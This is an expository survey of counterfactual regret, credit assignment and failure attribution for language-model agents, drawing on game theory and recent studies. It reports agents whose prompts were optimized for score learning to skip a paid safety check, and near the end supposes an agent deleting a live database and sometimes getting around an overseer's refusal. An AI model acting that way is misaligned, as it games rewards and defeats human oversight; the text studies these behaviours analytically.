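A second experiment is more convincing. Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of cases, depending on the model. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5–4.5% of cases. Also putting back the paragraphs about later consequences lowered this by at most 2.1 percentage points.

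So the models' choices hardly depended on the deeper lines they had written. However, the shallow paragraphs may already have contained the deeper ones' conclusions ("this move wins"), in which case deleting the deeper ones would have had little effect even if the models had relied on them. Chen and colleagues also point out that ignoring deep lines could be sensible if a model loses track of the board after a few imagined moves, because its conclusions about those positions would be unreliable.

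An engineer who planned this way would write out what she'd do after a failed check, then ignore that plan when deciding whether to deploy. The evidence comes from only one game and from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have surpassed. The analysis excludes some models because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic show only summaries of their reasoning.

Other evidence is more favourable to reasoning models. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked models what payoff a player could expect in unfamiliar games, and for 78 of the games it compared their answers with estimates of the payoff under optimal play. Reasoning models did better than other models, even when the others could write out their reasoning first. GPT-5's answers were close to those of a tree-search program, which suggests that it may have simulated play, although accurate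 estimates don't show how a model reached them.

### Planning with missing facts

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents plan with incomplete information. In one task, the agent has to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing which rooms connect. In the other, it has to move an object from one room of a house to another without knowing the layout or where most things are. Cautious agents used only what they had observed and planned as far as the next unexplored room. Bold agents made assumptions about whatever they didn't know, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned whenever a move failed.

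The two approaches solved similar numbers of problems. In the coin task, cautious agents made far fewer failed moves. Bold agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the model, but only if the prompt gave them statistics about the building (for example, that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of cases). Without the statistics, they mostly guessed wrong and saved few calls. The cautious agents never received the statistics, so the 40% reflects better information as well as bolder planning, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

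The models treated these statistics almost as facts, which is risky on a long route. If a route depends on five independent connections that each exist 83% of the time, the whole route exists only 39% of the time.

Both sorts of agent find out what situation they are in and then plan again, instead of writing a plan with branches, such as "go west, but if there is no door, go north". That works well when a wrong move does little harm, as in these tasks. The engineer can't wait until the check fails to decide what she would do, because whether she should deploy at all depends on that decision.

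### Three meanings of regret

Language models can express regret whether or not they feel anything. *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models* (2025) examines such expressions when a model receives new information after answering, and looks for the internal activity behind them. A model can write that it regrets an answer without working out how much better another answer would have been.

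In the theory of repeated decisions, regret is a number. It compares the player's total loss with the loss from the best single action, repeated every round:

hindsight regret = (total loss from the choices made) − (smallest total loss from any one action repeated throughout)

Suppose that in each round one of two actions brings a loss of 10 and the other no loss, and the two swap places every round. Repeating either action for ten rounds would lose 50. A player who always picks the wrong action loses 100, so her regret is 50, while a player who spots the pattern and loses nothing has a regret of −50. Regret can be negative because it compares a player's loss only with the loss from repeating one action.

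The calculation uses the recorded losses, even if an opponent chose them in response to the player's moves. It computes how she would have done by repeating one action against the moves her opponent made when she was playing differently. This cross-world question is easy to answer because the record already contains the opponent's moves.

Counterfactual regret applies to games where a player makes several decisions in a row. It measures how much better the player would have done by taking another action at one decision point, assuming they had played to reach that point.

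### The two layers of counterfactual regret

El Jaafari (2025), in *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, gives the standard formula. The value of action a at decision point I is

v(I, a) = Σₕ Σ_z π₋ᵢ(h) × π(ha, z) × u(z)

and the regret for not having taken it is

r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I).

A decision point can cover several histories h that look the same to the player, such as one for each card her opponent might hold. π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the other players' choices allow h, leaving out the player's own choices. π(ha, z) is the probability of reaching outcome z after action a at h if everyone follows their current strategy, and u(z) is the player's payoff at z. v(I) is the value of her current mix of actions at the decision point.

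Suppose chance and the other players allow a decision point with probability 0.5, and the player's own earlier choices lead there with probability 0.1. She has two actions, worth 10 and 2, and plays them equally often, so her current mix is worth 6. Her regret is 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 for the first action and 0.5 × (2 − 6) = −2 for the second. If we also multiplied by her own probability of 0.1, the regret for the first action would be only 0.2.

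The calculation nests one supposition inside another. The outer one is that the player had steered towards this point, which is why her own 0.1 doesn't count. The inner one is that she had then chosen the first action. They concern different decisions, so they can merge into "if she had steered here and chosen the first action". The outer supposition changes only her own moves. Luck and the other players' strategies stay as they were, so the 0.5 still counts. If the point covers several histories, she also has to judge which hands her opponent would probably hold there, which again means inferring hidden facts inside a supposition.

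The deployment example shows why the formula leaves out the player's own probability of reaching a decision. If the engineer would roll back or patch with equal probability after a failed check, recovery would take 40 minutes on average. Deploying would then take an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 minutes, the same as waiting, so she has no reason to deploy and might do it only one time in a hundred. Her counterfactual regret for not rolling back is 0.2 × (40 − 30) = 2 minutes, however seldom she deploys. Multiplying by her 1% chance of deploying would reduce it to 0.02 minutes, and she would be very slow to correct the mistake that makes deploying look unattractive.

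### From regret to equilibrium

Regret matching turns these numbers into a strategy. The player adds up the regret for each action over many rounds. She then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals and skips the rest. If three actions have totals of 6, 2 and −5, she plays the first 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never. If no total is positive, she plays all the actions equally often.

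At every decision point in a game, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) measures a player's regret over the actions she did not take. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced it in 2007 and proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of her positive regrets at the individual decision points. She can therefore improve her whole strategy by improving each decision separately.

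In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses, this brings both players' average strategies close to an equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain much by changing. Suppose Ann and Bob play T rounds, Ann wins u per round on average, and their total hindsight regrets are R_A and R_B. By the definition of regret, the best fixed strategy against Bob's moves would have won Ann u + R_A/T per round. The best fixed strategy against Ann's moves would have let Bob hold her to u − R_B/T. The gap between these two amounts, which is all that the two of them together could gain by changing, is

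(R_A + R_B) / T.

This gap shrinks towards zero if both regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Under CFR's usual guarantee, regret grows in proportion to the square root of T, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. Farina and colleagues prove a faster rate for their own variant, though some newer variants with the slower guarantee do better in practice.

The result is about average strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the players' latest strategies can keep cycling while their averages settle near one third for each move. The argument also requires two players with opposed interests. In other games, low regret leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium.

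### Do LLM agents have regret?

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the hindsight regret of language models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each round, the model received the loss each action would have produced in every earlier round, then gave probabilities for its next choice. The prompts told it to use this history but didn't mention regret. Some sequences of losses were random, some rose or fell steadily, and some went up and down in waves. The models also played repeated games with two to four players.

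A "no-regret" player's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so regret per round falls towards zero. GPT-4 met this standard in most of the tests, and it sometimes had lower regret than two well-known algorithms designed to keep regret low. GPT-4o did less well over 500 rounds, where it saw only the total loss for each action. For one type of random loss, its regret grew roughly as T^0.85, compared with T^0.60 and T^0.52 for the algorithms.

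When explaining their choices, the models tended to describe adding up or averaging past losses and then choosing partly at random, as the well-known algorithms do. Park and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on human decisions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that learns to predict the choices of people whose preferences it observes only imperfectly will behave like one of these algorithms. The theory predicted GPT-4's behaviour well when the model's regret was low but poorly otherwise.

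GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did badly in two cases. In one, the better action alternated from round to round, but noise made the pattern harder to see. GPT-4 had easily handled a less noisy version. In the other, an adversary saw the probability the model gave each action, then assigned a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other. In both cases, Park and colleagues couldn't rule out that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

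A model facing this adversary does best to give both actions the same probability. If it splits the probability 60/40, it loses 6 per round. The recorded losses of the two actions add up to 10 per round, so always taking the better one would have lost 5 or less per round on average, and the model's regret grows by at least 1 per round.

This case also shows that hindsight regret can differ from what would really have happened. A player who had repeated one action throughout would have lost 10 every round, because the adversary would have responded by penalizing that action each time. Hindsight regret is calculated with the adversary's recorded moves held fixed, so the better action appears to lose an average of 5 or less per round. A reviewer who read the regret as advice to repeat one action would make things worse.

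Park and colleagues also proposed a way to train models for low regret without labeling the right action. They generate many sequences of losses, compute the model's regret on each one, and adjust the model to reduce it, giving extra weight to the sequences where it did worst. Small networks trained this way did about as well as a standard algorithm in both cases where GPT-4 had failed. For a simple one-layer network, they proved that the best solution to the training problem is a known no-regret algorithm. But GPT-4 still had lower regret in the repeated games, and the trained networks handled only numerical losses.

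### When a solver computes the regret

Several newer systems leave the regret calculation to a separate program. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first tested eight models without such a program in two forms of poker. All eight lost to opponents based on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). In the simpler game, Leduc Hold'em, GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost 8 chips over 100 games, while Qwen2.5-3B lost 114.

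A small loss is a good result here, because nobody can expect to beat a near-equilibrium opponent when the players alternate positions. But luck can strongly affect the result over 100 games of poker. In Limit Texas Hold'em, o4-mini lost 105 chips to one computer player and won 111 from another. The losses are also weak evidence about current models, since *PokerSkill* (2026) reports expert-level poker from language models without extra training or a solver.

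Dai and colleagues then used a solver's regrets to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model first imitated about 5,000 examples of expert play with written reasoning. It then earned a higher reward for an action if the solver's regret for not playing it was above the average for the available actions. This training cut its loss to the CFR-based opponent in Leduc Hold'em from 68.5 chips to 34. When they instead trained the model to call a solver during play, the loss fell to 3 chips. The model had to learn to call the solver and use its output, but the solver computed the best action, so this result is no evidence that the model can compute regret itself.

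The party game Werewolf is harder to solve because players mostly talk, with no fixed list of things they can say. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) grouped a model's statements into a limited number of strategies, such as pretending to be a villager or defending a teammate. They then used a version of CFR to compute the regret for each strategy, and tuned the model towards the statements that the regrets favoured. Over three cycles, the model's win rate against its final version rose from 54% to 73% as the werewolves and from 18% to 27% as the villagers, with margins of error of around ten points.

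Xu and colleagues write that they prefer statements with lower regret. But in their formula, an action has high regret when it would have done better than the current strategy, so high regret is a reason to play it more. This may just be a slip in the wording, but it shows how easily "the regret of an action" can mean either regret for taking it or regret for not taking it.

In *Game of Thought* (2026), a model has to identify a hidden item by asking questions. The model proposes several questions, and the system builds a small game tree from them and uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to work out how to choose among them. In *TRACER*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use regret matching to decide when each of two models solving a problem together should speak. Suppose the current answer is wrong, the model that proposes answers would now get it right, and that model is equally likely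 to speak or stay silent. Speaking is worth 1 and silence −1, which average to 0, so the regret for not speaking is 1.

Li and colleagues call this counterfactual regret, but they don't weight it by the probability that chance and the other model allow the situation to arise. They update regret only for situations that come up, so situations that the system's own choices make rare get few updates. In the earlier example, regret would build up by an average of 0.2 per game instead of 2.

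Models can also help design such algorithms. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a model rewrites the code of CFR so that the algorithm reaches good strategies faster. This takes skill in programming and game theory, but the model doesn't have to work out its regret over its own decisions.

### Low regret and reasoning about regret

A player can have low regret without being able to reason about regret. Regret matching takes only addition and division, and a program that follows it can't explain the regrets it computes. A player can also reason correctly and then act against its reasoning. Dai and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen2.5-3B correctly explained that its hand was weak and that it should fold, and then raised.

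Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, looked for such mismatches at every decision in five small games with hidden information. After each move, a separate prompt asked the model how likely each of the opponent's possible hidden states was, such as holding a particular card. On average, the beliefs of all three models (Qwen, Mistral and OLMo) were further from the correct probabilities for an equilibrium opponent than the beliefs of a player who never updated. Kingston et al. then checked whether each move was a best response to the model's own stated belief. Where the moves responded to the state of the game, Qwen's were best responses 19 percentage points more often than chance and Mistral's 17 points more often, while OLMo's were best responses 4 points less often than chance.

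All three models are small, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model. The prompt about beliefs described the opponent as unexploitable, but the prompt about moves didn't describe the opponent. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the mismatch.

Reasoning can help models make choices that fit their own probability estimates. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the shortfall of a single decision into the part caused by wrong probabilities and the part caused by choosing badly given those probabilities. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a shortfall of 0.042 on one task, of which 0.035 came from bad choices. With more reasoning, the shortfall fell to 0.005, with none of it from bad choices.

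In one example from *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), reasoning reduced an agent's expected regret from 2.386 to 0.205, even though the beliefs that researchers decoded from its internal activity became less certain. In both studies, the researchers computed the regret.

The same is true of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), whose questions come closer to nesting. The researchers worked out what would have happened if a player had made a different decision. They call a regret "unforced" if the player could have taken a better offer, and "forced" if an earlier decision had ruled the better offer out. In one forced case, a player accepted an early offer and so couldn't accept a later one. If she had declined the first, then if the second had still come, she could have accepted it and finished with 11 chips' worth of value. But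 the other player might have made a different offer after seeing her decline.

None of these studies has a model state its counterfactual regret, and no other published test seems to either. Such a test would be easy to write, and wrong answers would help identify the model's mistake. In the example with actions worth 10 and 2, the correct answer is 2. A model that answered 4 would have ignored the chance of reaching the decision point, and one that answered 0.2 would have counted the player's own earlier choices.

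## Assigning credit and blame across many steps and agents

A long task often ends with a single result, such as whether a program works or a customer gets the right refund. Credit assignment means working out how much each step or agent contributed to that result. Counterfactual regret measures this in games with a fixed list of actions. But a language model's action can be any message or command, so its alternatives are harder to list and evaluate.

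### One reward for many steps

GRPO, a popular method for training language models, has a model attempt the same task several times and gives every step of an attempt the same score. In its simplest form, the score is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Every step of a successful attempt then scores 0.75, and every step of a failed one scores −0.25, even if the failed attempt contains 49 sensible steps and only one wrong command.

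Over enough attempts, useful steps should still receive more credit than other steps, because they occur more often in successful attempts. But longer tasks require more attempts. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts typical agent tasks at ten to more than a hundred turns.

A team can also succeed without taking the step that the reward was meant to encourage. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game where each agent has to avoid an unsafe option that only another agent can identify, and only by paying a fee. After an optimizer rewrote the prompts to raise the game score, the success rate of Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which its agents paid for the information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The option with the highest listed value was always the unsafe one, and the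 agents had picked up this pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another.

We can find out whether a step mattered by asking what would have happened if it had been different. Suppose a team of agents is partway through a task and has a 40% chance of success, averaged over the messages the next agent might write. If the chance is 70% after the message that agent actually writes, the message's credit is the difference, 0.3.

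### A bug that two checks would catch

A programmer submits a change that contains a bug. The test suite and a human reviewer both catch it. Either check alone would have kept the bug out of the product.

Leave-one-out credit is the result with everyone present minus the result with one contributor removed. If we score 1 for keeping the bug out and 0 for shipping it, the tests get 1 − 1 = 0 credit, because the reviewer still catches the bug without them. The reviewer also gets 0, because the tests would still catch it, even though the bug would have shipped if both had been removed.

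The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by adding the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. Whichever of the tests and the reviewer comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of one half, and the two credits add up to the full result. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) estimated Shapley credits of 0.44 and 0.45 in a simulated agent run with two interacting steps, and the total of 0.909 was very close to the correct 0.91. The exact calculation quickly requires a lot of computation as contributors are added, because it needs the result for every possible group of them. With 20 steps, there are over a million groups.

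The Shapley value doesn't show whether the company could drop one of the checks. Suppose the tests show only that something is wrong, and the reviewer can find the bug only with that warning. Both checks are now necessary, so leave-one-out credit is 1 for each, but the Shapley value is still one half for each.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 account of actual causation concerns what caused a result on a particular occasion. Suppose tests catch a bug that a reviewer would have caught if the tests had missed it. Under a simple "but for" criterion, the tests did not cause the bug to stay out, because it would have stayed out without them. Halpern and Pearl also consider whether the tests would have made the difference if the reviewer had missed the bug, which is a nested counterfactual that a solver could flatten. They would have, so the tests count as a cause, and so does the reviewer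 by the same reasoning. The account limits which other facts we may change, since otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. In a later version, Halpern lets us hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. The two checks together are then the cause, and each is part of it.

Now suppose the company runs the tests only on changes that the reviewer has approved. The reviewer rejects the change, so the tests never run. Leave-one-out credit is still 0 for both, because the tests would have caught the bug if the reviewer had missed it. The Shapley value still gives the tests one half, even though they didn't run. Halpern and Pearl's account credits only the reviewer. It lets us keep the fact that the tests didn't run and ask what would have happened if the reviewer had missed the bug. The answer is that the bug would have shipped. The question is cross-world because it puts a fact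 from the actual world into an imagined one.

Leave-one-out treats blame differently from credit. If both checks had missed the bug, each would get the full blame, because either could have prevented the failure by catching it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failed run can contain several steps that could each have prevented the failure, so there may be no single decisive step.

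*CausalFlow* (2026) cites Halpern and Pearl as inspiration for its way of blaming an agent's steps for a failure. A language model proposes several corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. This is a "but for" test. It leaves out Halpern and Pearl's further check on whether the step would have made a difference if other things had been changed too, so if two separate mistakes had each been enough to ruin the run, neither would count as responsible.

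### Running the alternative

The most direct way to estimate credit is to return to an earlier point and try alternatives. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of language models that communicate only through text. Its method, C3, restores the conversation to a chosen point and has the agent write several alternative messages. The rest of the team then finishes the task several times after each one. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other messages. If four messages lead to success in 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of continuations, the best one's credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

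This is an executed counterfactual, but it estimates an average rather than what would have happened on that particular run, because the agents' choices are partly random and each continuation samples them again. An answer about that run would require recovering the original random draws (abduction) and reusing them.

Reusing the same random draws in a counterfactual can mislead. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we want to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion. Keeping the randomness behind each word makes "2" more likely again, but in the lion scene option 2 is to confront the animal. Pona and colleagues therefore preserve the meaning of the choice, which here is caution. For assigning credit, the average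 outcome over new draws is usually more useful, because a step shouldn't get credit for good luck later.

Chen and colleagues checked C3 on a team of two agents against a reference that ran each alternative 16 times. With four runs per alternative, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two of these references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3's result was close to the best achievable.

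Running the alternatives helps less when they lead to nearly the same result. Chen and colleagues ranked alternatives for the first message in a team, using each half of the runs separately. The correlation between the two sets of rankings was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The noise in the estimates roughly doubled between two and ten agents, but the correlation fell mainly because the first of the ten agents had very little influence on the final answer. Four runs per alternative are far too few to detect such small differences.

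C3 also depends on restoring everything that affects later steps. In a text-only team, the transcript can contain all of it, but an agent that uses tools also depends on files, databases and other hidden state. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested their own system for saving and restoring such state, using a fixed program in place of a language model. When tools failed at random, restored copies of a state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states at a 5% failure rate and in 20 of 24 at a 20% rate. This happened because the system had not saved the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Once they saved that too, all 24 matched the original run.

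The mismatch didn't change the final grade in any case, so a check that compared only final results would have missed it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure how the mismatch affects a language model's behaviour.

An investigator also has to decide what to restore. A mistaken command can damage files, and it can leave a misleading record that the agent later reads. Rewinding to before the command and replacing it measures both effects together. Keeping the damaged files and correcting only the record measures what Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a controlled direct effect of what the agent is shown. They warn that this can pair a clean record with damaged files, a situation that would never arise naturally.

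### Predicting the alternative

Running every alternative takes a lot of computation, so many training methods use a critic, a model that learns from past runs to predict the reward after a given message. A critic estimates the same average as C3 without new runs, but people can miss its errors unless they check it against real runs. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a critic trained on the same runs as C3 had a correlation of only 0.29 with the reference. Training it on two and four times as many runs didn't close the gap. The experiment used a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems, so critics may do better elsewhere.

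Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, study agents that answer questions by searching for and reading documents. A model predicts the credit of each decision, and the system checks a small random selection of decisions by running both the chosen action and an alternative. For each decision it checks, it divides the prediction error by the probability of checking that decision and adds the result to the prediction.

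Suppose the predicted credit is 0.2, the true credit is 1, and the system checks one such decision in four. The estimate is 0.2 + 0.8/0.25 = 3.4 for a checked decision and stays at 0.2 for an unchecked one. Their weighted average is the true credit, 0.25 × 3.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 1. In a small test environment where Meng and colleagues could calculate the exact credit, these corrections reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. However, individual estimates can be far off, which can make training unstable.

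### Asking a language model in hindsight

Showing a language model the finished run and asking which step mattered takes even less compute. A prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asks for the single critical error in a failed run, defined partly as one without which the run could have succeeded. The model has to judge what would have happened without the error, because nobody reruns the task to check.

Zhang's survey calls such answers "model-relative". They give the model's prediction of what would have followed from the change, which may be wrong. Knowing how the run ended doesn't solve this, because success can follow a lucky step as well as a useful one.

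Sometimes the record isn't enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, restated here with a server. An agent restarts the server whenever a warning light is on, which is half of nights, and the server recovers every night. The log doesn't mention the light. The restarts may have been essential when the light was on and would have been harmless when it was off, in which case restarting every night instead of never would raise the chance of recovery from 50% to 100%. Or they may have been unnecessary when the light was on and would have broken the server when it was off, in which case restarting every night would lower the chance from 100% to 50%. The log is identical in both cases, so a model that reads it has to rely on what it knows about servers in general, which may not apply to this one.

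### Does better credit improve training?

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use hindsight only to choose where the model should restart its reasoning. When a model fails a problem, it reads its own reasoning and names the step where it thinks it first went wrong. The system returns to the point just before that step, has the model continue from there four times, and trains it on the results. A wrong guess wastes some computing time, but credit is still based on the results of real runs.

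Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 mathematics problems and tested them on ten sets of questions about mathematics, science and general reasoning. Their method scored highest of those compared on seven of the ten sets with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. Returning to a random step worked about as well as ordinary GRPO, so most of the benefit seems to come from the choice of step.

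On coding problems, OLMo's choices of how far to go back were compared with the step that Claude Opus 4.5 judged to be the first faulty one. OLMo went back far enough to remove the fault about half of the time. At least one of the four new attempts succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% of cases where the fault remained. This suggests that locating the mistake helps, though Claude's judgment is itself an imagined counterfactual. Going back further also leaves more of the solution to redo, which could explain part of the difference.

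Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team with C3 and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with a tight limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The team got 82.8% right, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same score and 69.3% for one that uses a critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved on the untrained model by 2.3 points across four tests, and the critic-based method by 1.2.

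Leave-one-out credit has done less well. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on pairs of agents in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver gets alone. Compared with a shared reward, this raised MATH500 scores by 1.0 to 2.2 points for four models trained with GRPO. That is only five to eleven problems out of 500, so chance could account for much of the gain. With a different training method, one model's score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Results on other tests were mixed, and leave-one-out credit used more compute than the shared reward.

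Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence rather than the value of what it wrote. Removal also leaves the other agents working from a transcript with a gap in it. Chen and colleagues prove that more runs don't remove the resulting error, but the error is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so it doesn't change which message looks best. This is consistent with a proof by Li and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, subtracting the Solver's solo reward doesn't bias the direction of training.

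Li and colleagues see it as an advantage that a redundant agent gets no credit, because this discourages free-riding. In the bug example, though, it would discourage both testing and review, since neither gets credit. If both stopped as a result, the bug would ship.

### Naming the agent and the step

The best-known test of whether models can find the cause of a failure is Who&When, which *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced. A model reads the record of a failed run by a team of agents and names the agent and step at fault. The right answer is the earliest step whose error led to the failure, according to an annotator. In June 2026, Shah put the best accuracy on steps at about 14%, but newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these percentages for runs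 that averaged nine steps (short) and 29 steps (long):

| Model | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 short and 28 long runs. If so, the best score on long runs, 39.3%, is 11 out of 28, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, and a model can do it without finding the mistake. Gemma 4B, a small model, named the right agent in 61% of long runs but the right step in 7%.

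Zheng and colleagues argue that small models hold information about faulty steps that doesn't show up in their answers. They trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from a model's internal activity. For Qwen 7B on short runs, the classifier was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. But unlike the prompted model, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, so it may have partly learned which positions in a run tend to be labelled faulty.

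The step labeled as the fault can be predictable without any analysis of what caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time on three sets of failed runs, beating every trained method tested. In these runs, the agent often failed by giving up before it had done everything required. One setting in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) had no written reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the fault 99.7% of the time.

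Some low scores come from disagreement about what counts as the decisive step. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 but could still correct it until step 9, the decisive step could be either the earliest mistake, at step 3, or the point of no return, at step 9. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that when one model, Mistral-Small-24B, was told to name the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

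Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the more basic objection that reading a finished record can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. In their example, from a test of attacks on AI agents, responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks and 84.6% of all attacks. Their large share of the successful attacks therefore doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

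### Checking the diagnosis by replay

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) score diagnoses of failed runs by testing the fixes they propose. They collected 62 failures by small models working in a simulated back office for an online shop. Another model reads each failed run, names one step and proposes a different action for it. The system restores the state before that step, checks that everything the original model had seen is reproduced exactly, and substitutes the new action. The original model then continues the task from there five times. As a control, the system also repeats the original action at that step and has the model continue five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

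The control matters because 27.7% of failed runs succeeded when the system restarted them from random steps without changing anything.

In one run, the worker failed only because its last email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models identified the email as the mistake and wrote a better one. With each replacement, the worker succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one when it repeated its own email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and all five continuations failed. Three of five had succeeded when the worker repeated its original refund.

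Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 raised it the least, by 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and Haiku gained 15.2 points when Canale and Soulis increased its effort.

These results are the clearest evidence on whether imagined credit agrees with executed counterfactuals, and they show that it does, but only loosely. Canale and Soulis had no human labels, so for each run they used the step that the other models named most often as the label. Repairs based on diagnoses that chose this step raised the success rate by 48.1 points, and the rest raised it by 30.5. But the models' ranking by how often they chose it had a correlation of only 0.43 with their ranking by how well their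 repairs worked. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but came eighth on repairs. The true correlation could be higher, since the repair scores were too close to separate the models reliably.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the model found the cause, because a late change can make up for an earlier mistake. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol choose the last step every time, its repairs still raised the success rate by 28.1 points, compared with 45.2 when it could choose the step freely. A repair can also fail because the model found the right step but proposed a poor replacement.

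A second test measured whether models could prevent failures rather than diagnose them afterwards. A supervising model watched the same runs unfold and could replace one action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect fell from 45.2 points to 30.6, while three other models showed no clear change. Sol tended to step in early and have the worker look something up, so the worker could still make the same mistake later.

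All these tests involve one change at a time, so they measure only single counterfactuals. In five of the 62 failed runs, no model repaired the failure, and some of those runs may have contained two mistakes that were each enough to cause it. Researchers could check this by replaying a run with one mistake corrected and seeing whether correcting the other as well makes it succeed, which would apply Halpern and Pearl's further question to blame.

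## Explaining decisions to overseers

An engineer who can't replay a model's decision can still ask the model to explain it. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer database while clearing out old data, and tells the engineer it did so because the ticket described the database as a test copy. An explanation of the form "I did A because of B" is useful to her if it lets her work out what the agent would have done without B. If the agent would have kept the database without that description, she can prevent the next accident by making sure tickets are accurate. If it would have deleted the database anyway, the explanation will lead her to correct the tickets, which won't prevent another accident.

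Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the decision. They usually can't check this directly, because nobody knows the cause of most things a language model does. But they can change the input and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

### Follow-up questions

An overseer usually has follow-up questions, such as "If you had known the database was live, would you have asked me for permission, and if I had refused, what would you have done?" She could answer this stacked supposition by experiment, correcting the ticket and running the agent 30 times. Suppose the agent asks for permission in 24 runs and she refuses each time. If it gives up in 21 of those runs and finds another way to delete the data in the other three, then it would usually have accepted a refusal but would have got around it about one time in eight.

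In the outage model, two suppositions about different variables could merge into one. Merging them here would mean stating in the ticket that the database is live and that the agent may not delete it. The agent would then have no reason to make a request, and the overseer would learn how it follows a standing rule, not how it reacts when she refuses a request. The suppositions have to stay separate because the refusal must follow a request that the agent makes only under the first one.

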